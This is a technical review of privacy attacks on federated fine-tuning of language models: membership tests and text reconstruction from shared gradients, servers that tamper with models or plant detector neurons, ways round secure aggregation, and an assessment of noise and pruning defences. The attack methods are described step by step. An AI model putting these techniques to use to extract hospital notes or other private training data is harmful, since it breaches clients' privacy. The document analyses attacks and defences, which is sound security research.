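The effect of text length is harder to explain. Four CoLA sentences have about 31 tokens in total and just fit into a module of width 32, whereas four MIMIC-III notes at the maximum length of 256 tokens have 1,024. On GPT-2, the attack scored higher on the notes than on the CoLA sentences with both kinds of module, although a capacity limit should make the notes much harder to recover. On Rotten Tomatoes and MIMIC-III, the scores with LoRA are between 75% and 80% of those with full fine-tuning, and the scores with adapters are about 60%, almost regardless of the model or the length of the text.

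Part of the explanation may be that FedSpy-LLM matches the gradients of all layers together, which gives it more information than the 32 directions of a single module. The training methods may matter too. SLoRA, the LoRA variant, uses ordinary federated training to find a good starting point before training the small matrices, and FedAdapter adds deeper and larger adapters as training goes on. Meerza and colleagues launched each attack at a randomly chosen iteration, so some updates may have come from more parameters than a width of 32 implies.

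ROUGE scores also cannot be converted into AUCs, and these experiments did not include a membership test. An attack that recovers half the words in a batch probably recovers enough to identify some members, but common words alone are not enough to distinguish two patients' notes that follow the same template.

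## What the server sees, and whether it follows the protocol

The number of token vectors in an update depends on how long the client trains before sending it, and on whether the server sees each client's update separately. Deng and colleagues tested ProjRes in the arrangement that reveals the most to an observer, where the server receives one client's gradient for one batch.

| Observer | What the observer receives | What a correct match would show |
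|---|---|---|
| Server, FedSGD | One client's gradient for one batch | The record was in that batch |
| Server, FedAvg | One client's total change after many local steps | The client trained on the record in that round |
| Server, secure aggregation | The sum of the clients' updates | At least one client trained on the record in that round |
| Another client | The successive global models | At least one client trained on the record |

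These observers all follow the protocol. A dishonest server can alter the model before the client trains it and recover much of the information that observers in the later rows don't see.

### Dropout and the one-batch gradient

Even in FedSGD, the server may be unable to reproduce the client's calculation. Wang and Li, in *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, checked the code of several earlier gradient attacks and found that every implementation computed the client's gradient with the model in evaluation mode. This mode switches off dropout, which a real client would normally leave on during training.

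They reran LAMP, an attack that searches for text whose gradient matches the shared one, on BERT-Base with dropout turned on for the client. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores.

| Dataset | No dropout | Dropout rate 0.1 | Dropout rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 90.0 | 80.0 | 50.0 |
| SST-2 | 73.7 | 33.3 | 30.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 65.4 | 47.1 | 43.1 |
| SQuAD (questions with passages) | 79.1 | 65.4 | 39.7 |

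The scores appear to come from individual examples, so the size of each drop is uncertain, but the direction is consistent.

Dropout should also weaken the projection test. Dropout at rate q usually multiplies the surviving values by 1/(1 − q). The vector entering the client's layer then differs from the server's version by about √(q/(1 − q)) of its length, or 33% at q = 0.1. That is close to the 41% that a non-member's residual can reach at a cosine of 0.91, so dropout immediately before the trainable layer could remove most of the gap between members and non-members.

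LoRA software often applies dropout at this point. *Gradient-Free Privacy Leakage in Federated Language Models through Selective Weight Tampering* (Rashid, Dasu and colleagues) used a rate of 0.05 in its LoRA experiments, which would produce a difference of about 23%. But Llama models normally train without dropout, and a server that sets the training configuration can ask clients to turn it off.

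### Many local steps in one update

With FedAvg, the client changes the model between gradients. After two steps, the total change is

θ₂ − θ₀ = −η[∇L(θ₀; batch 1) + ∇L(θ₁; batch 2)]

The server cannot separate the two gradients, so it does not know θ₁. For a record in batch 2, it can compute the hidden vector only under θ₀, whereas the client computed it under θ₁. Even a shift of 0.0001 in each of the 768 entries of BERT-Base's hidden vector can raise a member's ProjRes residual to about 0.08, eight times the recommended threshold.

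*DAGER* explains why an update may still expose its data. Let X_t contain the hidden vectors that enter a layer at step t, and let G_t contain the corresponding errors. After T steps of plain gradient descent, the layer's weights have changed by

W_T − W₀ = −η(X₀ᵀG₀ + X₁ᵀG₁ + … + X_{T−1}ᵀG_{T−1})

If each record's hidden vectors hardly change during local training, every term is a weighted sum of vectors that the server can compute. The update then resembles the gradient of one large batch containing every record the client trained on.

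The researchers tested this on a fully tuned GPT-2, with a client that held 16 film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes. The client trained for 10 epochs in batches of four, or 40 steps, and the attack still reached a ROUGE-1 score of 95.4. The score was 98.4 after two epochs and 96.0 after 20. Raising the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0005 lowered the score to 84.2, as expected if larger steps move the hidden vectors further.

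Sixteen reviews contain about 340 tokens, well below GPT-2's width of 768. One pass over 285 CoLA sentences would involve about 2,200 tokens, and one pass over a hospital's 1,600 notes of 200 tokens each would involve 320,000. The experiment therefore shows that repeated training on a few texts doesn't hide them, but not that an attack would work after a pass over a large dataset.

The experiment also did not combine FedAvg with LoRA or measure membership inference. *DAGER* tested LoRA separately, and Deng and colleagues developed ProjRes for FedSGD. Neither paper shows how well a projection test would detect members from a multi-step LoRA update.

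#### What freezing most of the model changes

Freezing the model helps the server because the layers before the first adapter do not change during local training, so a record's hidden vectors at that adapter stay the same. In Deng and colleagues' models, the first adapter comes after a full Transformer layer, so these vectors already reflect the surrounding text. With plain gradient descent and no dropout, the projection test remains exact at that adapter after any number of steps, as long as the tokens used do not exceed the adapter's capacity.

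LoRA modules in the first attention layer also have fixed inputs, but a match there could identify only words, not a whole note. Inputs to later layers reflect more context, but they change as the earlier modules train.

The last layer has the opposite trade-off. In a classifier, it may need room for only one vector per text, but those vectors change the most because every earlier module affects them.

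#### The effect of Adam

Many clients use Adam or AdamW, which scale each parameter's step separately. *From Efficiency to Leakage Privacy Backdoor in Federated Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the first Adam step is approximately −η times the sign of the gradient. In the earlier two-token example, the gradient columns (1, 1, 2) and (2, −1, 1) would become (1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1), apart from the factor −η. The member (1, 0, 1) happens to remain in their span, but the member (0, 1, 1) now has a residual whose absolute values sum to 1.

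When clients run Adam locally, the algebra behind the projection test therefore no longer holds, even after a single step. Clients lose this protection if they send raw gradients and the server applies Adam.

#### The case that updates leak very little

Wang and Li argue that clients have no immediate need for a dedicated defence because FedAvg and dropout already protect them well enough. They modified LAMP to match the change in the client's parameters instead of its gradient, and switched dropout off to isolate the effect. On a 14-word film-review sentence, the ROUGE-1 score for BERT-Base fell from 100 with the gradient to 20 with the full parameter change and 13.3 with a rank-32 LoRA update.

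However, the client in this test trained on one sentence for one step, so with plain gradient descent its parameter change would contain the same information as the gradient. The attack's failure on full fine-tuning must then come from LAMP's search or from the client's use of an optimiser such as Adam. For LoRA, another possible explanation is that A does not change in the first step if B starts at zero.

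The 40-step experiment in *DAGER* also shows that a different attack can succeed where LAMP fails. Wang and Li give good reasons to doubt attacks that assume a perfectly reproducible gradient, but their results do not show that updates are safe.

### Secure aggregation

In a common form of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose three clients have updates of 5, 2 and 4, and the masks are 7 for clients 1 and 2, −3 for clients 1 and 3, and 10 for clients 2 and 3. The clients send:

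- Client 1: 5 + 7 − 3 = 9
- Client 2: 2 − 7 + 10 = 5
- Client 3: 4 + 3 − 10 = −3

The masked values add up to 11, the correct total, but none of them reveals its client's update. Real protocols mask every number in the update and use arithmetic that makes each masked value look random.

In FedSGD, the sum of K clients' gradients for a linear layer is

X₁ᵀG₁ + X₂ᵀG₂ + … + X_KᵀG_K

where X_k and G_k now refer to client k. This is the gradient of one batch containing all the clients' records, so the token counts add up. The table gives approximate totals when each client uses 16 records.

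| Clients | CoLA | SST-5 | Notes of 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 310 | 3,200 |
| 5 | 620 | 1,530 | 16,000 |
| 30 | 3,700 | 9,170 | 96,000 |

The half-width adapter in Qwen2.5-14B has 2,560 outputs, which is enough for the short sentences of five clients, but not for those of 30 clients or for clinical notes.

A server might still detect members beyond this limit. Thirty clients with 16 sentences each are equivalent to one client with a batch of 480, and ProjRes worked well against some modules with batches of up to 1,024 short sentences. Secure aggregation alone may therefore leave a strong membership signal when texts are short, although it hides which client produced that signal.

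That anonymity helps most when many clients could hold the record. A clinical note usually exists at only one hospital, so a match in the sum identifies the hospital if the attacker knows where the note came from. Clients that collude with the server also weaken it, because they can subtract their own updates from the total.

#### Whether secure aggregation costs too much

Deng and colleagues think secure aggregation adds too much overhead for federated language models. This argument is weak for small modules, because the masks need only be as long as the update. With five hospitals and the rank-8 LoRA update described earlier, each client would generate four masks, or about 1.2 million random numbers in total. Generating them takes very little computation compared with running and training a language model.

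The overhead of secure aggregation rises when thousands of phones take part and some disconnect mid-round, because the protocol must then remove masks that no longer cancel. But *MineGrad* (Sami, Sen and Güler, 2026) cites a 2020 protocol with polylogarithmic overhead, which grows much more slowly than the number of clients. Shi and colleagues call secure aggregation the state-of-the-art defence and assume that the system they attack uses it. An analysis of hospitals with small modules should therefore treat it as a realistic option.

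### What other clients can learn

Secure aggregation does not hide the sum from other clients if they receive the global model before and after each round. With the simple FedSGD rule, a client can compute

(K/η)(θₜ − θₜ₊₁) = g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K

and subtract its own gradient. In a system with two clients, this leaves the other client's gradient exactly. With five hospitals, it leaves the sum of four.

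Rashid and colleagues studied a malicious client that searches the global models for text they have temporarily memorised. Their system had 100 clients and ran 700 rounds of FedAvg, with 20 clients per round and five local epochs each. They planted 200 invented texts containing phone numbers, card numbers, email addresses or postal addresses in the victims' data. The model memorised these texts more strongly in rounds where a victim took part, then gradually forgot them, so snapshots from those rounds leaked more than the final model.

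The malicious client first guesses which rounds included a victim from the weight changes in the layers that respond most to unusual text. With one victim, it found 86% of the victim's rounds, and 82% of the rounds it selected did include the victim. It then exaggerates the relevant weight changes in the saved models so that the models reproduce the memorised text more readily.

On Gemma-2b with rank-16 LoRA, this attack recovered 125 of the 200 secrets without interfering with training. The count rose to 137 when the client also sent manipulated updates, and to 142 when the server gave it the victims' local models. The attacker knew the text before each secret and had three guesses. These results are direct evidence that LoRA does not prevent leakage through intermediate models.

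The researchers tested membership inference on BERT, comparing the planted texts with 200 near-copies that contained different secrets. This is a stricter test than using random sentences as non-members. The highest recall (TPR) was 61%, with the server's help. Precision changed little across the attacks, so the improved versions found more members, but the texts they flagged were not much more likely to be members.

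The planted texts favoured the attacker because they were unusual and many appeared repeatedly. But the strongest attack also recovered 80 of 125 naturally occurring sensitive passages from Enron emails.

### A neuron that recognises one record

A dishonest server does not need to disentangle a crowded update, because it can arrange in advance for the target to stand out. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Federated Large Language Models*, designed weights that make one neuron respond only to the target's hidden vector, T. The first trainable layer computes the positive and negative parts of the difference between its input x and T:

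max(x − T, 0) and max(T − x, 0)

These values add up to ‖x − T‖₁, the sum of the absolute differences. A neuron in the second layer subtracts this sum from a small number τ:

z = max(τ − ‖x − T‖₁, 0)

If x equals T, then z = τ and the neuron is active. If every other input is more than τ away from T, the neuron stays inactive for all of them. An inactive neuron passes back no gradient, so a non-zero gradient for its bias shows that the target was in the batch.

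Suppose T is (1, 0, 1) and τ is 0.5. The target gives z = 0.5. The vector (0, 1, 1) is at distance 2 from T, so it gives z = 0 and contributes nothing to the gradient.

Vu and colleagues prove that an attack on two fully connected layers can achieve an advantage of 1, which means a TPR of 100% and an FPR of 0%. Building the weights takes time proportional to the square of the target vector's length. The proof assumes that different texts have different hidden vectors and that τ is smaller than the distance between any two of these vectors. The loss must also depend on the planted neuron, or the neuron's gradient would be zero even for a member.

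This attack has no capacity limit, because other tokens add exactly zero to the neuron's gradient. The same reasoning suggests that secure aggregation would not stop it, since clients without the record would also contribute zero. The server could also plant the neuron in only one client's model to learn whether that client's data contained the target.

#### The attention variant

Another attack is designed for clients whose first trainable layer is self-attention. An attention head replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the text. The server sets up one head to ignore the target token's direction. When this head processes the target, it weights all tokens equally and returns the average of their vectors. A second head returns the target's vector almost unchanged.

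The output layer subtracts one result from the other and applies a threshold. A large difference activates neurons in that layer and gives their weights a non-zero gradient. Two more heads detect differences with the opposite sign.

This version has a weaker guarantee. For n records of l tokens, its advantage is at least

P_proj + (P_proj)^(2nl) − P_box − 1

P_proj is the probability that two random token vectors have almost no component in common, and P_box is the probability that a random token lies very close to the average. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the bound approaches 1 for them.

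Because of the exponent, a small drop in P_proj greatly weakens the bound. For 40 records of 32 tokens each, the exponent is 2,560. Ignoring P_box, the guaranteed advantage is about 0.77 if P_proj is 0.9999, but only 0.08 if P_proj is 0.999. Real hidden vectors are often very similar, so the theorem may guarantee little even where the attack works well.

#### Results on five models

Vu and colleagues tested batches of 40 texts from IMDB, Yelp, a Twitter emotion dataset and a finance dataset, and attacked an early, a middle and a late layer of each model. The table gives average AUCs for versions of the attack that test one token's vector, and for an earlier attack that trains a neural network to recognise the target.

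| Model | Two-layer attack | Attention attack | Earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| RoBERTa | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| DistilBERT | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| GPT-1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Each figure averages 480 trials. About half would have been non-members, so even zero false positives can rule out only FPRs above roughly 1.2%. For the two-layer attack, but not for ProjRes, a theorem gives a separate reason to expect an FPR near zero.

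The perfect results do not transfer directly to the small modules that clients normally train. For BERT-Base, the two-layer attack needs 1,536 outputs in the first layer, but the half-width adapter has only 384. Vu and colleagues suggest testing only part of the target when space is limited, which in this adapter would be 192 of the vector's 768 entries.

A standard adapter also has no activation function after its second layer, and LoRA has none between A and B, so the server would need to choose the module's design as well as its weights. Sami and colleagues note that LoRA's lack of an activation function also blocks several earlier reconstruction attacks.

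### Reconstructing text through rank-4 LoRA

MineGrad overcomes this obstacle by altering the frozen model as well as the LoRA modules. The server supplies a poisoned model that works as follows.

1. It adds a distinctive vector to each position in the text, with values of about 100 and −100 in a different pair of entries for each position.
2. Most of the frozen layers pass the token vectors on unchanged, and the last layer averages them.
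3. The server sets LoRA's A to zero and chooses B so that each row of A's gradient gives almost all its weight to one position. (Sami and colleagues use the letters A and B the other way round.)
4. When the client returns this gradient, the server rescales each row, subtracts the position vector and looks up the nearest word.

Reversing LoRA's usual starting values makes the gradient for A informative from the first step. Each module reveals up to r tokens, so four layers at rank 4 are enough for a 16-token text. BERT-Base has eleven usable layers, so at rank 4 the modules on the attention output reveal at most 44 tokens. Using the value modules too would double this to 88, still far short of a 200-token clinical note.

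Sami and colleagues tested texts of 16 tokens from five classification datasets. Reconstruction was essentially perfect on BERT-base and both sizes of RoBERTa. On BERT-large, scores on ROUGE-L, which also takes word order into account, were between 0.91 and 0.94. The table shows how much the attack recovered from larger batches on RoBERTa-base at rank 4.

| Batch size | Tokens recovered across the five datasets |
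|---|---|
| 8 | 97.8% to 99.8% |
| 16 | 85.8% to 91.1% |
| 32 | 60.2% to 66.3% |
| 64 | 41.6% to 52.2% |

A complete reconstruction also reveals membership, since the server can compare it with the target. Recovering half the tokens would identify a distinctive text but might not distinguish two notes from the same template.

These results show that a low rank does not protect a client from a server that controls the base model, but the attack in *DAGER* performed much worse once the rank fell below 16, the number of tokens in the text. However, MineGrad's advantage requires a strong assumption, because the poisoned model is not designed to remain useful.

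### Reconstructing records despite secure aggregation

Shi and colleagues designed NeuroImprint to keep the model useful and to work with many local steps, Adam and secure aggregation. The server alters only an adapter that runs alongside the word-embedding layer. This adapter compresses all the token vectors in a record, joins them into one long vector and computes a single number from that vector. The server divides the range of possible values into intervals and assigns one neuron to each interval.

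A special activation function activates a neuron only when a record's value falls in that neuron's interval. If only one record activates the neuron and the client uses plain gradient descent, the server can recover the compressed record by dividing the change in the neuron's weights by the change in its bias, much as UTR does with gradients.

If the neuron changes only once, Adam has no earlier gradients to mix into the update, but it still loses some detail because it keeps mainly the gradient's signs. The altered adapter adds the same number to every entry of a token's vector, and the next normalisation step removes it, so the adapter has almost no effect on the model's predictions.

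The server gets around secure aggregation by sending this adapter only to the victim and sending the other clients a version whose neurons almost never activate. The other clients' changes to these weights are close to zero, so the server can read the victim's changes from the sum.

The experiments used ten clients with 800 records each, and every client made one pass over its data in 16 steps. The altered adapter had 2,000 neurons, and the server had 2,000 records similar to the clients' for choosing the intervals. According to the paper's summary, the attack recovered 59% to 79% of the victim's records across BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2-1.5B and Llama 3.2-3B. At least one result was lower, at 53% for Qwen2 on SQuAD with AdamW.

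Collisions explain much of the shortfall. If 800 records fall randomly into 2,000 equally likely intervals, about 67% will have an interval to themselves. With plain gradient descent, the recovered records were nearly identical to the originals, with an average cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of at least 0.979 on AG News and SQuAD. With AdamW, the average similarity on the same datasets was between 0.668 and 0.926.

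To infer membership, the server could compute which neuron a target note should activate. If that neuron did not change, the victim almost certainly did not train on the note. If the neuron did change, the server would still need to compare the recovered text with the note, because another record could have activated the same neuron.

### Whether clients would notice

Each of these attacks leaves visible traces. In the two-layer attack of Vu and colleagues, the first layer's biases contain the target's hidden vector and its negative. MineGrad inserts position values of about 100 into a model whose word embeddings normally have entries between −1 and 1. NeuroImprint needs an unusual activation function and a very large adapter. For BERT with 384 tokens per record, the adapter's main layer would have about 49 million weights, seven times as many as all the half-width adapters in Deng and colleagues'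 BERT-Base combined.

Sami and colleagues argue that clients may miss such signs because they often download models without verification and train them in the background. Their attack also needs only one round, so a client that later notices poor accuracy may already have exposed its data. Missing the signs is more plausible for phones than for a few hospitals with technical staff. Rashid and colleagues, by contrast, consider attacks that alter a well-known model's architecture easy to detect. They also note that a server caught tampering could lose its reputation.

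Hospitals could compare the frozen model's checksum with that of the public release before training, which would expose MineGrad. That check would miss NeuroImprint, which leaves the base model unchanged. If the hospitals compared the trainable modules they receive, they would detect the special copy sent to the victim, but not a planted module that the server sends to everyone. To prevent the server from planting a module, the hospitals could agree on the module's design and generate its starting weights themselves. In later rounds, they would also need a way to check that the new weights are the average of their updates.

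## Do noise and pruning stop the attack at a tolerable cost?

To protect its records from a server that follows the protocol, a client can alter the gradient before sending it, either by adding random noise or by pruning, which sets most of the entries to zero. Both changes make the gradient less useful for training as well as for the attack. Deng and colleagues conclude that neither defence balances privacy and accuracy well, but their experiments leave out much of what a client would need to judge that trade-off.

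### Clipping and noise

The standard way to add noise is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, describe in two steps. The client first clips each record's gradient vᵢ, shortening it to length C if it is longer:

vᵢ ← vᵢ × min(1, C/‖vᵢ‖)

It then adds up the b clipped gradients, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry, and divides by the batch size:

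update = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_b + noise) / b

Clipping limits how much one record can change the sum of the gradients, and the noise hides a change of that size. Clipping alone doesn't stop the projection test, because it changes the weights on the hidden vectors without removing any of the vectors.

Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found that DP-SGD greatly reduced reconstruction from gradients in image models, with a moderate loss of accuracy. A variant based on explicit regularisation kept the accuracy but did not prevent reconstruction. A method can resemble private training without protecting the gradient, which is also a problem for the idea that LoRA acts as built-in noise.

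### The limit on any attack

Let D be a dataset that contains the target record, and let D′ be the same dataset without it. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, give the usual definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

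The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S contain every update that would lead the attacker to call the target a member. The probability on the left is then the true positive rate, and the one on the right is the false positive rate:

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

This holds for every attack, even if the attacker knows all the other records and the exact distribution of the noise. With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and an FPR of 1%, the TPR is at most 2.718 × 1% + 0.001%, or about 2.7%. If the attacker initially thought there was a 50% chance that a note was in the data, a match would raise that probability to at most 73%.

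Combining the inequality with its swapped version also limits the AUC, to e^ε/(1 + e^ε) when δ is negligible.

| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.525 |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.731 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.881 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.993 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.9997 |

When ε is about 5 or higher, the definition of differential privacy alone does not rule out an almost perfect attack. Real attacks usually do much worse, but a client that counts on this is relying on experimental results that a better attack could overturn.

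### Protecting a record or a whole client

In the definition above, D and D′ differ by one record. If a patient has ten notes at a hospital, a guarantee of ε = 1 for each note becomes ε = 10 for the patient. Replacing one record with another counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so it can double ε.

Client-level privacy instead compares datasets that differ in everything one client holds. This makes sense for phones, where each client is one person. It is very demanding for five hospitals, because the noise has to hide the influence of one hospital's entire archive, about a fifth of the data. It may also be unnecessary if the hospitals have announced that they are taking part.

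The noise must also be added before the server sees the update. Chen and colleagues tested UTR, the text reconstruction attack, by having the server add noise after combining the clients' gradients. This can protect clients from people who see the combined result, but not from the server, which is the attacker in their threat model.

### Why noise breaks the exact test

In the earlier two-token example, the gradient's columns were (1, 1, 2) and (2, −1, 1). Suppose noise changes them to (1.1, 1, 1.9) and (2, −0.9, 1). The plane they span tilts slightly, and both members now have residuals of about 0.10 instead of zero. The non-member (1, 1, 0) has a residual of 1.93 instead of 2. The recommended threshold of 0.01 would miss both members, although a higher one would still find them.

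Noise causes a bigger problem for the attack when the gradient has more columns than the batch has tokens. For a batch of 16 CoLA sentences, adding independent noise to every entry raises the rank of BERT-Base's adapter gradient from at most 120 to 384. The gradient then spans half of the 768 dimensions, and most of the directions in that span are unrelated to the batch. The noisy gradient of a square query matrix would span the whole space, so every text would have a residual of zero however little noise the client added.

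The noise also interferes with training, because its total length grows with the number of parameters. BERT-Base's half-width adapters have about 7.1 million parameters, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per entry has a length of about 270, compared with at most 1 for a record's clipped gradient. For the rank-8 LoRA modules described earlier, the noise would have a length of about 54. Smaller modules therefore need less total noise for the same privacy guarantee, which is an advantage even if their unprotected gradients reveal members.

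### ProjRes with noise

Deng and colleagues tested noise on BERT-Base with adapters, using a clipping bound of 1.0. The table gives ProjRes's AUC on CoLA for each batch size and the trained classifier's accuracy.

| Noise σ | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 4 | Batch 8 | Batch 16 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.551 | 0.797 | 0.996 | 0.943 | 0.863 | 84.06% |
| 0.1 | 0.582 | 0.568 | 0.534 | 0.532 | 0.524 | 51.03% |
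| 1 | 0.490 | 0.520 | 0.501 | 0.522 | 0.507 | 50.92% |
| 1.5 | 0.545 | 0.500 | 0.504 | 0.522 | 0.511 | 55.73% |

Without a defence, the classifier's accuracy was 91.17%. Noise of 0.01 lowered it by about 7 percentage points, and the attack still had an AUC of 0.863 at the usual batch size of 16. Noise of 0.1 or more brought the attack close to chance, but the classifier learned almost nothing.

Noise protected less early in training. After one epoch with noise of 0.1, ProjRes still had an AUC of 1.000 at batch size 1 and 0.911 at batch size 2, but 0.537 at batch size 16. With noise of 0.01, its AUC was at least 0.999 for batches of up to 8. Gradients usually shrink as a model fits its data, and clipping doesn't enlarge small ones, so the same noise hides them better later in training and protects short fine-tuning runs the least.

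The uneven results for noise of 0.01 may have the same cause. The AUC rises from 0.551 at batch size 1 to 0.996 at batch size 4, then falls. The main table appears to come from about epoch 10, and a client with batches of 1 takes 16 times as many steps per epoch as one with batches of 16. With batches of 1, the model may have fitted the sentences so closely that their gradients were smaller than the noise. After one epoch, the AUC fell steadily as batch size increased, as expected from the capacity limit.

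#### The missing ε

Deng and colleagues write in their abstract that ProjRes "remains effective even under strong differential privacy defenses", but they don't report ε for any noise level. They also don't specify whether the client clips each record's gradient or whether it adds the noise before or after averaging. These choices make a large difference. The table below assumes that the client clips each record's gradient to length 1 and sends one gradient for a batch of 16, with δ = 0.00001. The AUC limits apply to an attacker who knows the other 15 records and is testing whether the target is present or absent.

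| Noise σ | ε, noise on the sum | Highest AUC | ε, noise on the average | Highest AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,400 | 1.00 | 45 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 92 | 1.00 | 2.6 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

If the client clipped only the whole batch's gradient, one record could change that gradient by up to 2, and the guarantees would be even weaker.

On either reading, noise of 0.01, the only level at which ProjRes worked well at batch size 16, gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. The strong results after one epoch with noise of 0.1 came from batches of 1 and 2, where ε would be far above 10 even if the client added the noise after averaging. The experiments therefore don't show that ProjRes works under strong differential privacy.

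#### Which task the accuracies describe

The accuracies probably come from a different dataset. About 69% of the sentences in CoLA's validation set are grammatically acceptable, so a classifier that always answered "acceptable" would beat one with an accuracy of 51%. SST-2, the film-review dataset that Deng and colleagues used in their preliminary measurements, has 872 sentences in its validation set. All the accuracies in the defence experiments, including the 91.17% without a defence, correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 872.

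In that set, 444 of the 872 sentences are positive. That is 50.92%, exactly the accuracy with noise of 1, so the model probably labeled every sentence positive. The noise ruined the classifier, but the AUCs and accuracies seem to describe different tasks, so they do not measure a trade-off on either task.

Chen and colleagues reported a much smaller drop in BERT's accuracy, from 81.2% with noise of 0.0001 to 69.2% with noise of 10. They did not name the dataset. If it was CoLA, a classifier could score about 69.2% by labeling every sentence "acceptable", so the model with noise of 10 may not have learned anything either.

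### Pruning

A client that prunes its gradient sends only the entries with the largest absolute values. If the client in the two-token example keeps only the two largest entries, the columns become (0, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 0). The member (1, 0, 1) still has a residual of 0, but the member (0, 1, 1) now has a residual of 1, the same as the non-member (1, 1, 0).

Pruning cost much less accuracy than noise in the experiments by Deng and colleagues.

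| Entries removed | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 4 | Batch 8 | Batch 16 | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.000 | 0.855 | 0.817 | 0.707 | 0.694 | 0.46 points |
| 90% | 0.954 | 0.788 | 0.714 | 0.589 | 0.550 | 1.84 points |
| 99% | 0.730 | 0.746 | 0.694 | 0.603 | 0.537 | 3.56 points |
| 99.9% | 0.609 | 0.779 | 0.664 | 0.580 | 0.513 | 9.75 points |

At batch size 16, pruning 90% of the entries lowered accuracy by less than 2 points and left the attack with an AUC too close to guessing to distinguish in a test of this size. Noise of 0.01 lowered accuracy more and protected less. Pruning therefore defends against the published form of ProjRes with little loss of accuracy at the batch size used in the main experiments.

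Pruning was a much less reliable defense for small batches. With 99% of the gradient entries removed, the attack's AUC at batch size 1 was 0.730 in the main table, 0.999 after one epoch and 0.941 after 20 epochs.

Pruning also provides no formal guarantee, because it adds no randomness. With a batch of one record, a server that knows the target's label and can reproduce the client's calculation could compute the target's gradient, prune it in the same way and check for an exact match. Even removing 99.9% of the entries would not prevent this. The AUC is only 0.609 at that setting because the projection test misses information that remains in the gradient.

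Chen and colleagues similarly found that UTR still recovered about 65% of the text after 90% pruning, about 25% after 99%, and less than 5% after 99.9%. They do not give the batch size for this test, so the results can't be compared directly with those for ProjRes. Even so, an AUC near chance is weak evidence that a pruned gradient is safe.

### Private fine-tuning with a stated ε

Private training usually needs its own settings. Marek and colleagues searched over learning rates, numbers of epochs and batch sizes for each privacy level, and clipped gradients to 0.1. Deng and colleagues describe no such search, so the collapse to 51% shows only the effect of adding noise to one set-up, and a tuned set-up might lose less performance.

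#### DP-FedLoRA

*DP-FedLoRA* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2025) tested noise in a federated system with 20 clients, two of which took part in each of 200 rounds. Each client trained rank-32 LoRA modules for Llama-2 7B on general instructions, clipped the matrices A and B to a norm of 0.1, and added Gaussian noise before sending them. The table shows scores averaged over seven federated training algorithms at ε = 25.

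| Benchmark | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 44.2 | 42.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 39.0 | 37.8 |
| CRASS (counterfactual reasoning) | 35.6 | 22.7 |

The losses on MMLU and BBH are small, but these benchmarks mostly test abilities the model acquired before fine-tuning. Xu and colleagues give no scores for the untuned model, so the private version may have kept its old abilities without learning much from the clients. This is plausible because, by their formula with δ = 0.00001, the noise in a rank-32 matrix A of width 4,096 would have about 70 times the norm of the clipped matrix.

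The guarantee is weak despite the noise. At ε = 25, the factor e^ε is about 72 billion, which puts no practical limit on an attack. One passage calls a larger ε a stricter privacy constraint, when it is a looser one. The formula also assumes that a client's data can change a clipped matrix by at most 0.1, but two matrices clipped to length 0.1 can differ by 0.2. The paper gives no δ and does not add up the privacy loss over the roughly 20 rounds in which each client takes part.

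Xu and colleagues define neighbouring datasets as differing by one sample, but they clip the client's whole update, so the noise would offer the same protection even if the client's whole dataset changed. Clipping each record's gradient separately could give record-level protection with less noise. They did not run a membership attack, but they did confirm that smaller modules have the benefit of lower variance in the noisy update, which grew 16-fold when the rank rose from 8 to 128.

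#### Audits of LoRA and prefix tuning

Marek and colleagues attacked models they had trained with DP-SGD. They adapted Pythia 1B to six datasets, treating each chunk of 256 tokens as a record. Their strongest attack compares the model's loss with that of a shadow model trained on similar data. The table gives average AUCs, where LoRA has rank 8 and the prefix has 64 trained vectors.

| Data and method | No noise | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
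|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to pre-training data, LoRA | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Similar to pre-training data, prefix tuning | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Similar to pre-training data, full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Different from pre-training data, LoRA | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Different from pre-training data, prefix tuning | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Different from pre-training data, full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

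The private models still improved on the data they were tuned for, so private fine-tuning can be useful. LoRA generally offered the best balance between privacy and performance. At a perplexity of 4.8 on GitHub code, the attack had an AUC of 0.60 against LoRA and 0.83 against full fine-tuning. Attackers without a suitable shadow model did much worse. When they used the original Pythia model as a reference, their AUC was at most 0.55 against LoRA at ε = 8.

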